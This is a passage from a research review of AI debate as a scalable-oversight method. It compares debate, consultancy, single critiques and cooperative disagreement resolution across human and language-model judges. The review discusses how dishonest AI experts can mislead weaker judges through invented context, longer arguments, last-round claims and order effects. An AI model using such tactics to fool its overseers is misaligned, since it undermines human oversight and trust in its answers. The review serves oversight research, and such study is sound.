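The researchers used wrong options that had fooled hurried readers, that careful readers considered the best distractor, or that met both criteria. They reported accuracy separately for each group.

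| Wrong option | Story only | Story and quotes | Story, quotes and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Best distractor for careful readers | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

For every type of question, judges were most accurate with the quotes and no arguments. Accuracy was still higher with both than with the story alone, but adding arguments to the quotes reduced it by 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points. The released data cover about 1,470 questions, and three workers judged each one in each condition. That sample is large enough that a ten-point gain from the arguments would have been very hard to miss.

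The time limit probably doesn't explain it either. In pilots, extending the limit from 60 seconds to 90 or 120 made little difference to judges who saw the arguments, and in the main experiment most people answered before their time was up. Trust may have been part of the problem, since nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey had stopped using the arguments or never started, but these workers were no less accurate than the others.

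The researchers suspected that debate needed rebuttals, because a judge who reads two independent cases has to find their weaknesses alone. They tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). New writers replied to each of the original arguments and could add more quotes. The judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers in a pilot. They gave one judgement after the first arguments and another after the replies. They had access to the story and up to five minutes for each judgement.

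Judges could also abstain. Under one payment scheme this made sense if they were less than 60% sure, and under the other if they were less than 75% sure. These were their final judgements:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstain below 60%** | | | |
| Story and quotes | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| **Abstain below 75%** | | | |
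| Story and quotes | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

When judges gave an answer, their error rate under the weaker incentive to abstain was 19% without arguments and 22% with them. Under the stronger incentive, it was 17% either way. None of these differences was statistically significant. Replies didn't help much either. Under the stronger incentive, the share of right answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after judges read the replies, but it rose almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%, among judges who saw only quotes.

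Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. When Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of arguments and replies out of ten, every category averaged above seven. About 90% of the replies supporting right answers and 85% of those supporting wrong ones clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. However, some questions, such as those about a story's mood, may have made the task harder because they had a partly defensible wrong option that even a perfect reply couldn't fully refute.

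### What could explain the contrast

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for why debate helped in their experiment but not in the earlier ones. First, their debates had no fixed end, so a debater always had to expect that the opponent would get a chance to expose a lie. Second, their judges could ask questions, and third, their judges couldn't see the story.

The missing story seems the most important of these. In the single-turn study, people given only the story and 90 seconds were already right 62% to 70% of the time, which left less for the experts to add. Judges could also click on a misleading quote and read the lines around it, which only the opponent can supply in a debate where the story is hidden.

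The other two explanations have less support. The New York debates had no fixed end but averaged only 2.7 rounds, not much longer than the two-turn study's exchange. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy in sessions fixed at three rounds, so it doesn't need an open-ended format to do better. Their human judges were equally accurate in debates whether or not they could ask questions.

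There is another difference, which I think matters at least as much.

Parrish and colleagues compared debate with a condition in which judges already had quotes chosen by both sides, while the New York University experiments compared it with a consultant who chose quotes for one side only. Both results fit the possibility that debate helps mainly by giving judges evidence. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later compared debate with two separately written cases and found that rebuttals added little.

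The participants differed too. At New York University, the same people debated and judged for months, learned the right answer after every session and met to discuss what had gone wrong. The earlier judges also got feedback on their accuracy, but they never debated or discussed the cases with the people who had written the arguments. The studies differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed. An experiment that hid the story from human judges and gave some of them only the quotes from both sides would settle much of the question.

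### Limits in later experiments

Later experiments with language models as experts have mostly replaced the judge's decision to stop with a fixed number of rounds.

| Study | Debaters' turns | Limit per turn | Order | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single turn | 1 | 500 characters, plus up to three quotes of 250 | Independent | Judge can see the story |
| Michael and colleagues | Judge decides | 750 characters, including 250 of quotes | Simultaneous, then sequential | Verified quotes |
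| Khan and colleagues | 3 | 150 words | Simultaneous | Verified quotes |
| Carro and colleagues | 3 | 100 words | Simultaneous | No hidden text |

Khan and colleagues gave consultants 300 words per turn, so a full transcript could contain up to 900 words of expert argument in either debate or consultancy. Because the number of rounds was fixed, both formats had the same maximum for the whole session, whereas at New York University only the maximum per round was the same. Even if the experts had used every word for quotes, they would have revealed less than a fifth of a typical story.

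**Verified quotes** have the clearest effect on judge errors. In the same study, the researchers told the judge to trust only quotes that the software had verified. When they removed the quotes and left only the arguments, GPT-4 Turbo judged less accurately in both debate and consultancy. Quotes alone, as mentioned earlier, worked better than the usual mix of quotes and arguments. Without verified evidence, a dishonest expert can invent a consistent alternative story, and a judge who hasn't read the original can't tell which version is real. Even with verification, model judges sometimes believed quotes marked as unverified, despite their instructions.

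Length limits matter because judges tend to favour whoever writes more. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer ones won more often with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Some apparent improvements in debating skill had also come with much longer arguments, so the researchers couldn't tell whether skill or length explained them. They settled on asking for 100 words and rejected anything outside 70 to 150.

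People show the same tendency, though less strongly. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and every extra quote added about 4.2 points. Right and wrong arguments were about equally long, so this didn't favour either side overall. It could favour one side in training, because a model that wins by writing more will learn to write more. Models did learn this in the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, before they introduced a word limit.

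The number of rounds seems to matter less for debate than for consultancy. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that changing it had little effect on their results. Khan and colleagues ran both formats for up to six rounds on 400 questions. In debates, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same as rounds were added, while GPT-3.5 Turbo got markedly worse after two rounds. In consultancies, accuracy improved with more rounds, mainly because dishonest consultants became less convincing under further questioning. An experiment with one or two rounds will therefore tend to show a larger advantage for debate than one with six, even with the same questions, experts and judges.

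Khan and colleagues chose three rounds, although model judges did best with one or two. Debaters need at least three rounds to present a case, criticise their opponent's and defend their own. Using three rounds also avoided the early stopping seen at New York University.

Experiments haven't fully measured the trade-off between simultaneous and sequential turns. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous turns because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker when turns are sequential. But simultaneous turns delay each rebuttal by a round and leave both final speeches unanswered, whereas sequential turns leave only one unanswered. If turns are sequential, randomly assigning the honest debater to speak first or second stops the bias from consistently helping one side, but the bias still causes some judge errors.

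A fixed last round creates a similar problem, because debaters who know when the session will end can save a misleading claim for that round, when nobody can reply. If the judge decides when to stop, debaters have to be ready for another round, but the judge may stop before the honest side can respond. Michael and colleagues recommend debates without a fixed length to avoid the last-round problem, while the later studies used predictable endings to keep sessions the same length. None of these experiments compared the two stopping rules on the same questions, so their effect on judge errors is unknown.

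## Choosing what to compare debate with

Researchers can get opposite results for debate depending on what they compare it with, even when the questions, experts and session rules are the same. The clearest example is a judge who believes everything the consultant says.

### A judge who always believes the consultant

A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is wrong exactly when the consultant is wrong. In assigned consultancy, a coin toss decides which answer the consultant argues for, so the judge's error rate is 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses the answer, and if it chooses correctly 90% of the time, the judge's error rate is 10%. The error rates differ even though the judge behaves the same way in both formats.

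Now suppose the same judge is wrong in 20% of debates. That error rate is 30 percentage points lower than with assigned consultancy, but twice as high as with open consultancy.

The comparison can also reverse the ranking of two judges. Take a more careful judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones:

- In assigned consultancy, this judge's error rate is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 30%, much better than the trusting judge's 50%.
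- In open consultancy, it is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 14%, worse than the trusting judge's 10%.

The consultant in the open format gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so checking lowers the judge's error rate only if the judge rejects wrong answers more than nine times as often as right ones. The careful judge rejects them only five times as often, so checking raises the error rate. An experiment with open consultancy should therefore report the consultant's error rate next to the judge's, because a judge who agreed with every answer would have the same error rate as the consultant.

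### The argument for open consultancy

Roger recommended open consultancy as a baseline and also argued in *Open consultancy* that it can beat debate. After training, the developer doesn't need a judge and takes whichever answer the expert picks.

Letting the consultant choose which answer to defend helps when the judge is erratic. Suppose the best argument for the right answer is slightly more convincing on average than the best argument for the wrong one, but the judge's reaction to any single argument is mostly noise. The right answer then wins only slightly more than half of debates. A trained consultant can't predict the noise, so it gets the most reward by always defending the right answer. In another of Roger's examples, the judge understands only quotes in Spanish and the expert doesn't know this. The judge has to guess in most debates, but the consultant still does best by choosing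 the right answer, in case this judge can read the quote.

A consultant can also work through a long calculation before choosing a side. An expert with an assigned side has less reason to do so, since half the time the calculation would support its opponent.

Roger expected these advantages to matter in practice. He gave a 70% probability that a trained open consultant would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY. He gave a 50% probability that one that reasoned before choosing an answer would beat both on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

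Training the judge is difficult because a judge who learns from sessions with a mostly truthful consultant may learn to trust it completely. The consultant then gets the maximum reward whatever it says, so training no longer improves it. Roger's solution is to train the judge on consultancies where the consultant's side is assigned and the correct answer is known, and to have the judge ignore it when a consultant has chosen its own side.

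### The case for assigning sides

The researcher who defended the 50/50 split in reply to Roger also pointed out that debate can have an open version too. A model trained through debate would learn to choose the answer most likely to win and defend it against the next most likely one. On this view, open consultancy should be compared with open debate, and assigned consultancy with assigned debate. That seems right, because when assigned debate is compared with open consultancy, the expert's choice of answer gives the consultancy judge extra evidence.

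Akbir Khan, lead author on the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, objected to a different point, the assumption in Roger's examples that an argument is equally convincing whether or not the judge also sees a reply to it. Khan said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert who saw only one of them might accept it, but a judge who saw both would have to choose. He therefore saw no reason to assume that the truth is more convincing than a lie in a consultancy, and without that assumption open consultancy loses its advantage over assigned consultancy.

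Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable systems, but said experiments would have to show when this starts to matter. He also accepted assigned consultancy as a way to study how debate works, rather than as a method anyone would use.

Assigned consultancy therefore tests the worst case in the sense that it makes the expert lie often enough to show whether the judge can resist. It doesn't produce the highest possible error rate, because a deceptive consultant free to choose its answer would make the trusting judge err on every question.

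An experiment with assigned consultancy is more useful if it reports separately how often judges accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Readers can then estimate the judges' error rate for an expert of any reliability, as in the calculation for the careful judge. The estimate will be rough, because Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges caught fewer errors when the expert had chosen the wrong answer itself rather than being assigned it.

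### What each control isolates

Several conditions fall between a judge working alone and a full debate. They help identify which part of the debate makes a difference.

| Condition | What the judge sees | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question | The judge's own ability to solve the task |
| Answer alone | The question and the expert's answer | The benefit of seeing an answer |
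| One consultant | The answer and the expert's defence of it | The effect of hearing one side |
| Two independent consultants | Two answers, each with a defence | The extra work of a second expert |
| Single critique | The answer and one critique | The first objection, without any rebuttals |

Comparing debate with direct answering combines all of these effects, and it can be especially misleading when the expert writes its own solution. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used. When it saw a stronger model's solutions without any arguments, it correctly judged 75.8% of them as right or wrong. With a debate, it correctly judged 91.7%. A comparison with direct answering would attribute the whole gain of 79 percentage points to debate, although 63 of those points came from seeing a solution.

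Debate requires a second expert, and the extra computation might help even without any opposition. Comparing debate with two independent consultants controls for this. Elasky and colleagues tested two consultants on programming problems with two pairs of Qwen models. Adding the second consultant raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717 for the stronger pair, but the change wasn't significant. For the weaker pair, it significantly lowered macro-F1, from 0.694 to 0.638. More text from experts therefore didn't produce the gains that debate did. The researchers call this experiment preliminary. It also changed the judge's task, because each consultant wrote its own solution and the judge had to assess both.

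### Five pairs of models on code and puzzles

The full experiment by Elasky and colleagues, from May 2026, included all of these controls. It used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution must pass hidden tests. It also used the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a model must infer a rule from a few example grids and produce the exact output for a new one. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

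The expert model wrote a solution. In consultancy, it then defended it in two speeches. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as critic, first stating whether it agreed with the solution and why. Both copies then gave two speeches, writing simultaneously in each round. The critic lost if it disagreed with a solution the judge found correct, so it had a reason not to object to everything.

The gains in this table are in points of macro-F1, with 95% confidence intervals.

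| Expert, judge | Task | Expert solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
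| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges and had no detectable effect on the other two. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points, measured without the instructions to be suspicious, as the more reliable estimate of the first gain, so the three gains range from about 7 to 16 points. Most of the improvement came from fewer false acceptances. As a share of all sessions, these fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections changed by less than 3.

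The judges' error rates can also be compared with those of two rules that need no judgement. One is to accept every solution, as the trusting judge does, and the other is to copy the critic's initial verdict. The error rates of both rules can be calculated from the published solve rates and the share of critics' verdicts that were wrong.

| Error rate | Accept every solution | Answer alone | Consultancy | Single critique | Debate | Copy the critic |
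|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B judging | 26.3% | 21.7% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash judging | 37.5% | 24.2% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| Opus 4.5 judging | 39.5% | 37.0% | 30.3% | 20.0% | 19.3% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B judging | 32.3% | 16.7% | 18.1% | 18.0% | 16.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-4B judging | 34.8% | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% | 23.7% |

Every judge did better in consultancy than by accepting every solution, so consultancy was a fair comparison for debate here. But the three judges who benefited from debate did about as well as they would have by copying the critic, to within about 2.5 percentage points.

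The mathematics experiments raised the same worry that judges may copy the critic. The problem of judges trusting the consultant too much has partly become one of judges trusting the critic too much. Testing judges with deliberately misleading critics would be the equivalent of assigned consultancy.

### One critique or a whole debate

A single critique worked as well as a full debate. For the three successful pairs, the two formats led to the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions, with no significant difference in macro-F1. For the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, rebuttals turned 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but accuracy barely changed.

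The rebuttals therefore added considerable cost but no measurable value. For the larger Qwen pair, a single critique and the verdict cost about 2 cents per problem, compared with 6 cents for a debate. For Opus on the puzzles, the figures were 76 cents and $1.55. Neither includes the cost of writing the solution.

The debates had only two rounds and the experts hadn't trained for them, so rebuttals might be more useful in longer debates or with trained debaters. Speeches that don't change verdicts could also still help train the model, for example by giving it more varied arguments to learn from. Elasky and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

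### Two conditions for a useful critic

Models are often better at checking solutions than at producing them, and it would be natural to expect a critic to help wherever this is true. It was true of all five expert models, so it can't explain why debate helped only three judges. Elasky and colleagues instead propose two conditions that must both hold:

- The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer.
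- The judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. A judge who merely summarises what each side said won't benefit.

One programming problem was judged both with and without a critic. The program had to build a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number s. The expert's code rejected a request as impossible only if s was less than n, but the real minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples from the problem statement, added one trivial case, and accepted the code. With a critic, which pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked out the minimum for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The code would go on to build a tree for this request, although the smallest possible sum is 5, so the judge rejected the code.

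On another problem, the critic correctly said that the code failed when the input was 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that wrongly gave the program a special rule for 0, and it dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. The first column of figures below is the critic's macro-F1 minus the judge's macro-F1 when the judge saw only the answer, estimated from the published error shares.

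| Judge | Critic's advantage | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 19 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 12 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | −6 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 point | 67% | 53% |

The pattern is clear, but five pairs are very few to infer a rule from. With three successes and two failures, a measure unrelated to debate would rank all three successes above both failures one time in ten by chance. Elasky and colleagues also considered the judge's general ability and the expert's advantage at checking over solving, and neither fitted. If three measures are unrelated to debate and independent of each other, the chance that at least one fits is about 27%.

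The two conditions, a judge who checks carefully and a good critic, also held or failed together in every pair, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary or whether they are just two signs of more capable models. The task might also explain the results, since both pairs that worked on puzzles benefited from debate, but only one of the three that worked on code did.

The size of the critic's advantage doesn't predict the size of the gain. Opus had the smallest advantage of the three successful pairs but the largest gain. No person checked Claude's labels, so the exact percentages for checking are uncertain, but the drop from 82% to 31% is too large to be due to sampling chance.

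Better evidence for the first condition comes from changing the judge while keeping the transcripts the same. With the stronger Qwen judge, debate's advantage fell to 3.3 points. With the simpler instructions as well, it fell to 1.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. This comparison uses only one set of transcripts, but the judge was the main thing that changed.

The later mathematics experiments complicate the picture, because there gpt-oss-20B did benefit from debate, though only in comparison with consultancy.

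Elasky and colleagues recommend a small audit before using debate on a new kind of task. A developer would take some questions with known answers, compare the critic's verdicts with the judge's when the judge sees only the answer, then read a few debates to see whether the judge checks the objections. The audit is sensible even if the two conditions turn out not to be a general rule, because a critic who knows no more than the judge has little to offer.

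### The opposite result three months earlier

Elasky and Nakasako's February 2026 experiments used a similar idea but different tasks and weaker models. In them, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B | Five models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Judges | GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-4B | Five models, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash |
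| Code problems | BigCodeBench+, an early corrected version | CodeContests+ |
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Solutions in each debate | One or two | One |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |

The worst results came from code debates in which two experts each wrote a solution and defended it. The judge, GPT-5-nano, accepted 90% of the wrong solutions after debate, compared with 39% after two independent consultancies and 30% with only the solutions. When both solutions were wrong, it gave the correct verdict 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy.

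Compared with showing the judge only the solutions, debate changed 21% of the judge's verdicts, and 76% of those changes made accuracy worse. Two consultancies changed only 4.6%. At the time, Elasky and Nakasako attributed this to judges being too credulous. A judge who watches two confident experts answer each other's objections tends to assume that at least one of them is right.

Another explanation in the May study is that many of the code problems had faulty tests or ambiguous instructions. In one task, the program had to save three files in the same folder, and the test required all three to have the same name, which is impossible. Both experts gave the files different names, and the judge accepted both solutions, but both failed the test. This would count as two false acceptances, although the judge was right. If debate helped judges see that such solutions were sound, that would have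 made it look worse than consultancy.

The February version had already repaired some of these problems. A later review of the original dataset, done mostly by language models, found at least one flaw in 646 of its 1,140 tasks, so many flaws probably remained. But faulty tests can't explain the results on the puzzles, where the answer is a fixed grid. When GPT-5-mini wrote one solution and a copy of it acted as critic, the judge was 72.6% accurate after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. This setup was close to the design used in May, so removing the second solution doesn't explain the reversal either.

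The strength of the models is probably part of the explanation. Qwen3-4B judged in both studies, and debate didn't help it in either. In February, choosing the best of four drafts for each speech raised accuracy after debate on the same puzzles from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell to 75.0%. Better arguments were therefore enough to reverse that result. But the models, tasks and formats all changed between the two studies, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

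### Letting the experts settle the dispute

Debate can also be compared with a format in which the experts cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented in July 2026, two experts first answer a question separately. If they disagree, they look for the crux, the claim or step that their disagreement depends on. After each turn, either expert may switch to the other's answer. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then decides.

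The researchers tested this on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which exactly one expert was right, with GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B as judges. The figures are the judges' average accuracy, except for the last row, which is the accuracy of the better expert before any discussion.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
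| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Judges were 12.9 percentage points more accurate on average with disagreement resolution than with debate, but debate was a weak baseline. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge choosing between them by coin toss would have scored 50%, slightly more than judges scored after a debate. Disagreement resolution beat two independent consultants by only 5.1 points on average, and it did worse than them with the first pair of experts. Always taking the better expert's first answer would have beaten every format on average, but the judge would need to know which expert is better.

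The researchers also compared judges of different strengths, using only the first pair of experts. Disagreement resolution did 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with the two stronger groups. The probable reason is that the judge hardly matters in this format. Its accuracy is roughly

P(both experts end up right) + P(they still disagree) × P(judge picks the right one)

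The experts agreed on at least 96% of the questions in every dataset, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Weak judges gain by leaving the decision to the experts. A stronger judge could have used the arguments in a debate to reach a better decision, but has nothing to decide once the experts agree. This makes the reversal plausible, but the experiment used one pair of experts and three datasets, so it needs to be repeated.

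Leaving the decision to the experts is risky because they can agree on a wrong answer. This happened on more than a third of the questions even though one expert had started with the right answer, and the researchers call it an agreement trap. They also assume that the experts are honest, and say that debate would be just as vulnerable if they weren't. That is doubtful, because a debater can't concede and always has a reason to expose a lie, whereas a dishonest expert in disagreement resolution only has to persuade the other one. Assigning one expert a wrong answer and telling it to persuade the other would test this directly.

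## How people and language models differ as judges

How hard a question is depends on the judge. Carro and colleagues gave the same 100 questions about science and technology to people and to language models. Before any help from an expert, people were wrong about half the time, three small open models were wrong 26% to 32% of the time, and five commercial models 7% to 15%. Debate could therefore correct many more mistakes by people than by the commercial models, even if it worked equally well for both.

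Judges also differ in what they already believe. A judge who knows nothing about a question with two possible answers will be wrong about half the time, in both directions. A judge with a false belief about the subject will be wrong more often, and mostly in the same direction. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably think that the United States lost interest in supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s because it wasn't viable. (In fact the country banned such flights.) A debate only has to inform a judge who knows nothing, but it has to change the mind of a judge with a false belief. It can also lead a judge with a true belief away from the right answer.

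### Recruiting people who start out right and wrong

Carro and colleagues chose ten topics that most people know little about. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten questions that each offered a true and a false specific statement. The false specific statements were consistent with the false general one.

Participants first chose between the two general statements, which showed whether their prior belief was right. They then answered one specific question and rated their confidence. The next step was either a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words, or a three-round assigned consultancy with one copy, after which they answered again. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and if one belief was too common in a condition,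 they randomly removed some of the people who held it.

| | Prior belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | Right | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| | Wrong | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| **Consultancy** | Right | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| | Wrong | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

After a debate, 19 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed from right to wrong. More people changed their answers after consultancy, but 16 went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, so they were no more accurate overall. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

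The 16-point gain after debate is probably an overestimate. The debate group started at 41%, well below the other groups, and people who guess wrong at first will sometimes guess right the second time without having learned anything. Two further groups help check this. They read debates in the same format and answered again before discussing the question with others.

| People who read a debate | Number | Right before | Right after |
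|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Later discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Later discussed it with two language models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

Only the first group's gain is statistically significant on its own. Across all three groups, 58 people changed to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, a net gain of about 10 points. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, although this slightly overstates the evidence because some people read the same debate. So debate probably helped these judges, but by less than the headline result.

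The evidence that debate helped more than consultancy is weaker. With all 324 debate readers included, the change in accuracy was about 13 points higher for debate than for consultancy, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 points in favour of consultancy to 28 in favour of debate. Only 80 people took part in consultancies, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain from consultancy.

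Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned. Another 89 participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. Someone who had read about the American ban might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. That may be true, but 58.4% isn't significantly better than guessing, and the two questions may not have been equally hard.

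### How the mix of beliefs sets the human baseline

If a share s of the judges has the right prior belief, then

overall accuracy = s × (accuracy with the right belief) + (1 − s) × (accuracy with the wrong belief)

In the debate-only group, s was 47/92, or 0.51, so accuracy before the debate was 0.51 × 61.7 + 0.49 × 20.0 = 41.3%. A different mix would have changed both the baseline and the gain:

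| Share with the right belief | Right before | Right after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 47% | 23 points |
| 51% (actual) | 41% | 58% | 16 points |
| 90% | 58% | 68% | 10 points |

These figures are only illustrative, because neither subgroup's gain was statistically significant. But they show that the same debates could look more than twice as useful if the researchers recruited more people who were initially wrong.

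An even mix works well in an experiment because researchers can see whether debate corrects some judges and misleads others. It wasn't very artificial here, since Carro and colleagues report that beliefs were already fairly evenly split before they removed anyone. But the raters a developer hires might have a very different mix of beliefs, and the experiment's average would then be a poor guide to their error rate.

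The average also hides the results for people with a wrong prior belief, who were still right only 44.4% of the time after a debate. Using their verdicts as training rewards would favor false answers over true ones on these questions, though by a smaller margin than before the debate.

### Language models on the same questions

The model judges read the same debates. They read each one twice, with the argument for the true statement first and then with it second.

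| Judge | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 (significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 (significant) |

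Carro and colleagues conclude that people correct their judgements through debate but weaker models don't. This comparison is unfair to the best models in the table. GPT-5.2 made 30 mistakes in 198 before the debates and 19 after, a 37% reduction, compared with 28% among people in the debate-only group. Gemini 3 Flash started with only 14 mistakes, so no method could have given it a gain of 16 points. Debate corrected six of the mistakes and caused no new ones, but the change wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

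The high baselines can't explain why other models got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer from right to wrong 17 times and from wrong to right only five times.

Much of the problem with the small models was that they favoured whichever debater they read first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, which was better than before it read a debate, but only 42.4% of the time when that argument came second. For Gemma the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A developer could detect this with little extra work by showing the judge both orders and setting aside any verdict that changes.

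### Giving models false beliefs

Carro and colleagues instructed each model to hold either the true or the false general belief, to bring the models' baselines closer to people's. The commercial models then started at about 50% on average.

| Judge | Told the true belief | Told the false belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
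| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o had statistically significant average gains of 10 and 7 points, close to the gain of about 10 points among the 324 people. So some models also benefit from debate when their initial error rate is the same as people's.

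Consultancy had a different effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it had the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it had the false one. Because the consultant defended each statement equally often, we would expect this pattern from a judge that tends to go along with the consultant regardless of its instructions. The two changes partly offset each other, so average accuracy fell only from 51.5% to 48%.

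However, a model instructed to believe something false differs from a person who is mistaken. The model may well be able to identify the right answer, since it usually gives it without the instruction. The instructions also required the model to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these two requests may conflict. GPT-5.2 may therefore have become less accurate with the false belief because the debate gave it better material for its role, rather than because the false arguments convinced it.

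The models also applied their assigned beliefs more consistently than people applied their real ones. Their first answers fit their general beliefs 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

People and models can't be cleanly compared as judges, because the models have too much prior knowledge unless they are instructed to ignore it, and following that instruction is partly role-play. Questions about a text hidden from the judges, or about events after the models' training data ends, would be a better test because both kinds of judge would start without knowing the answers.

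### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They put the existing answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each answer as a vote. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy in any of the human conditions. The gain from before to after the debate was statistically significant with both voting methods.

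These gains look larger than those of individual judges, but the arithmetic of voting can account for the difference. If three judges make independent mistakes and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

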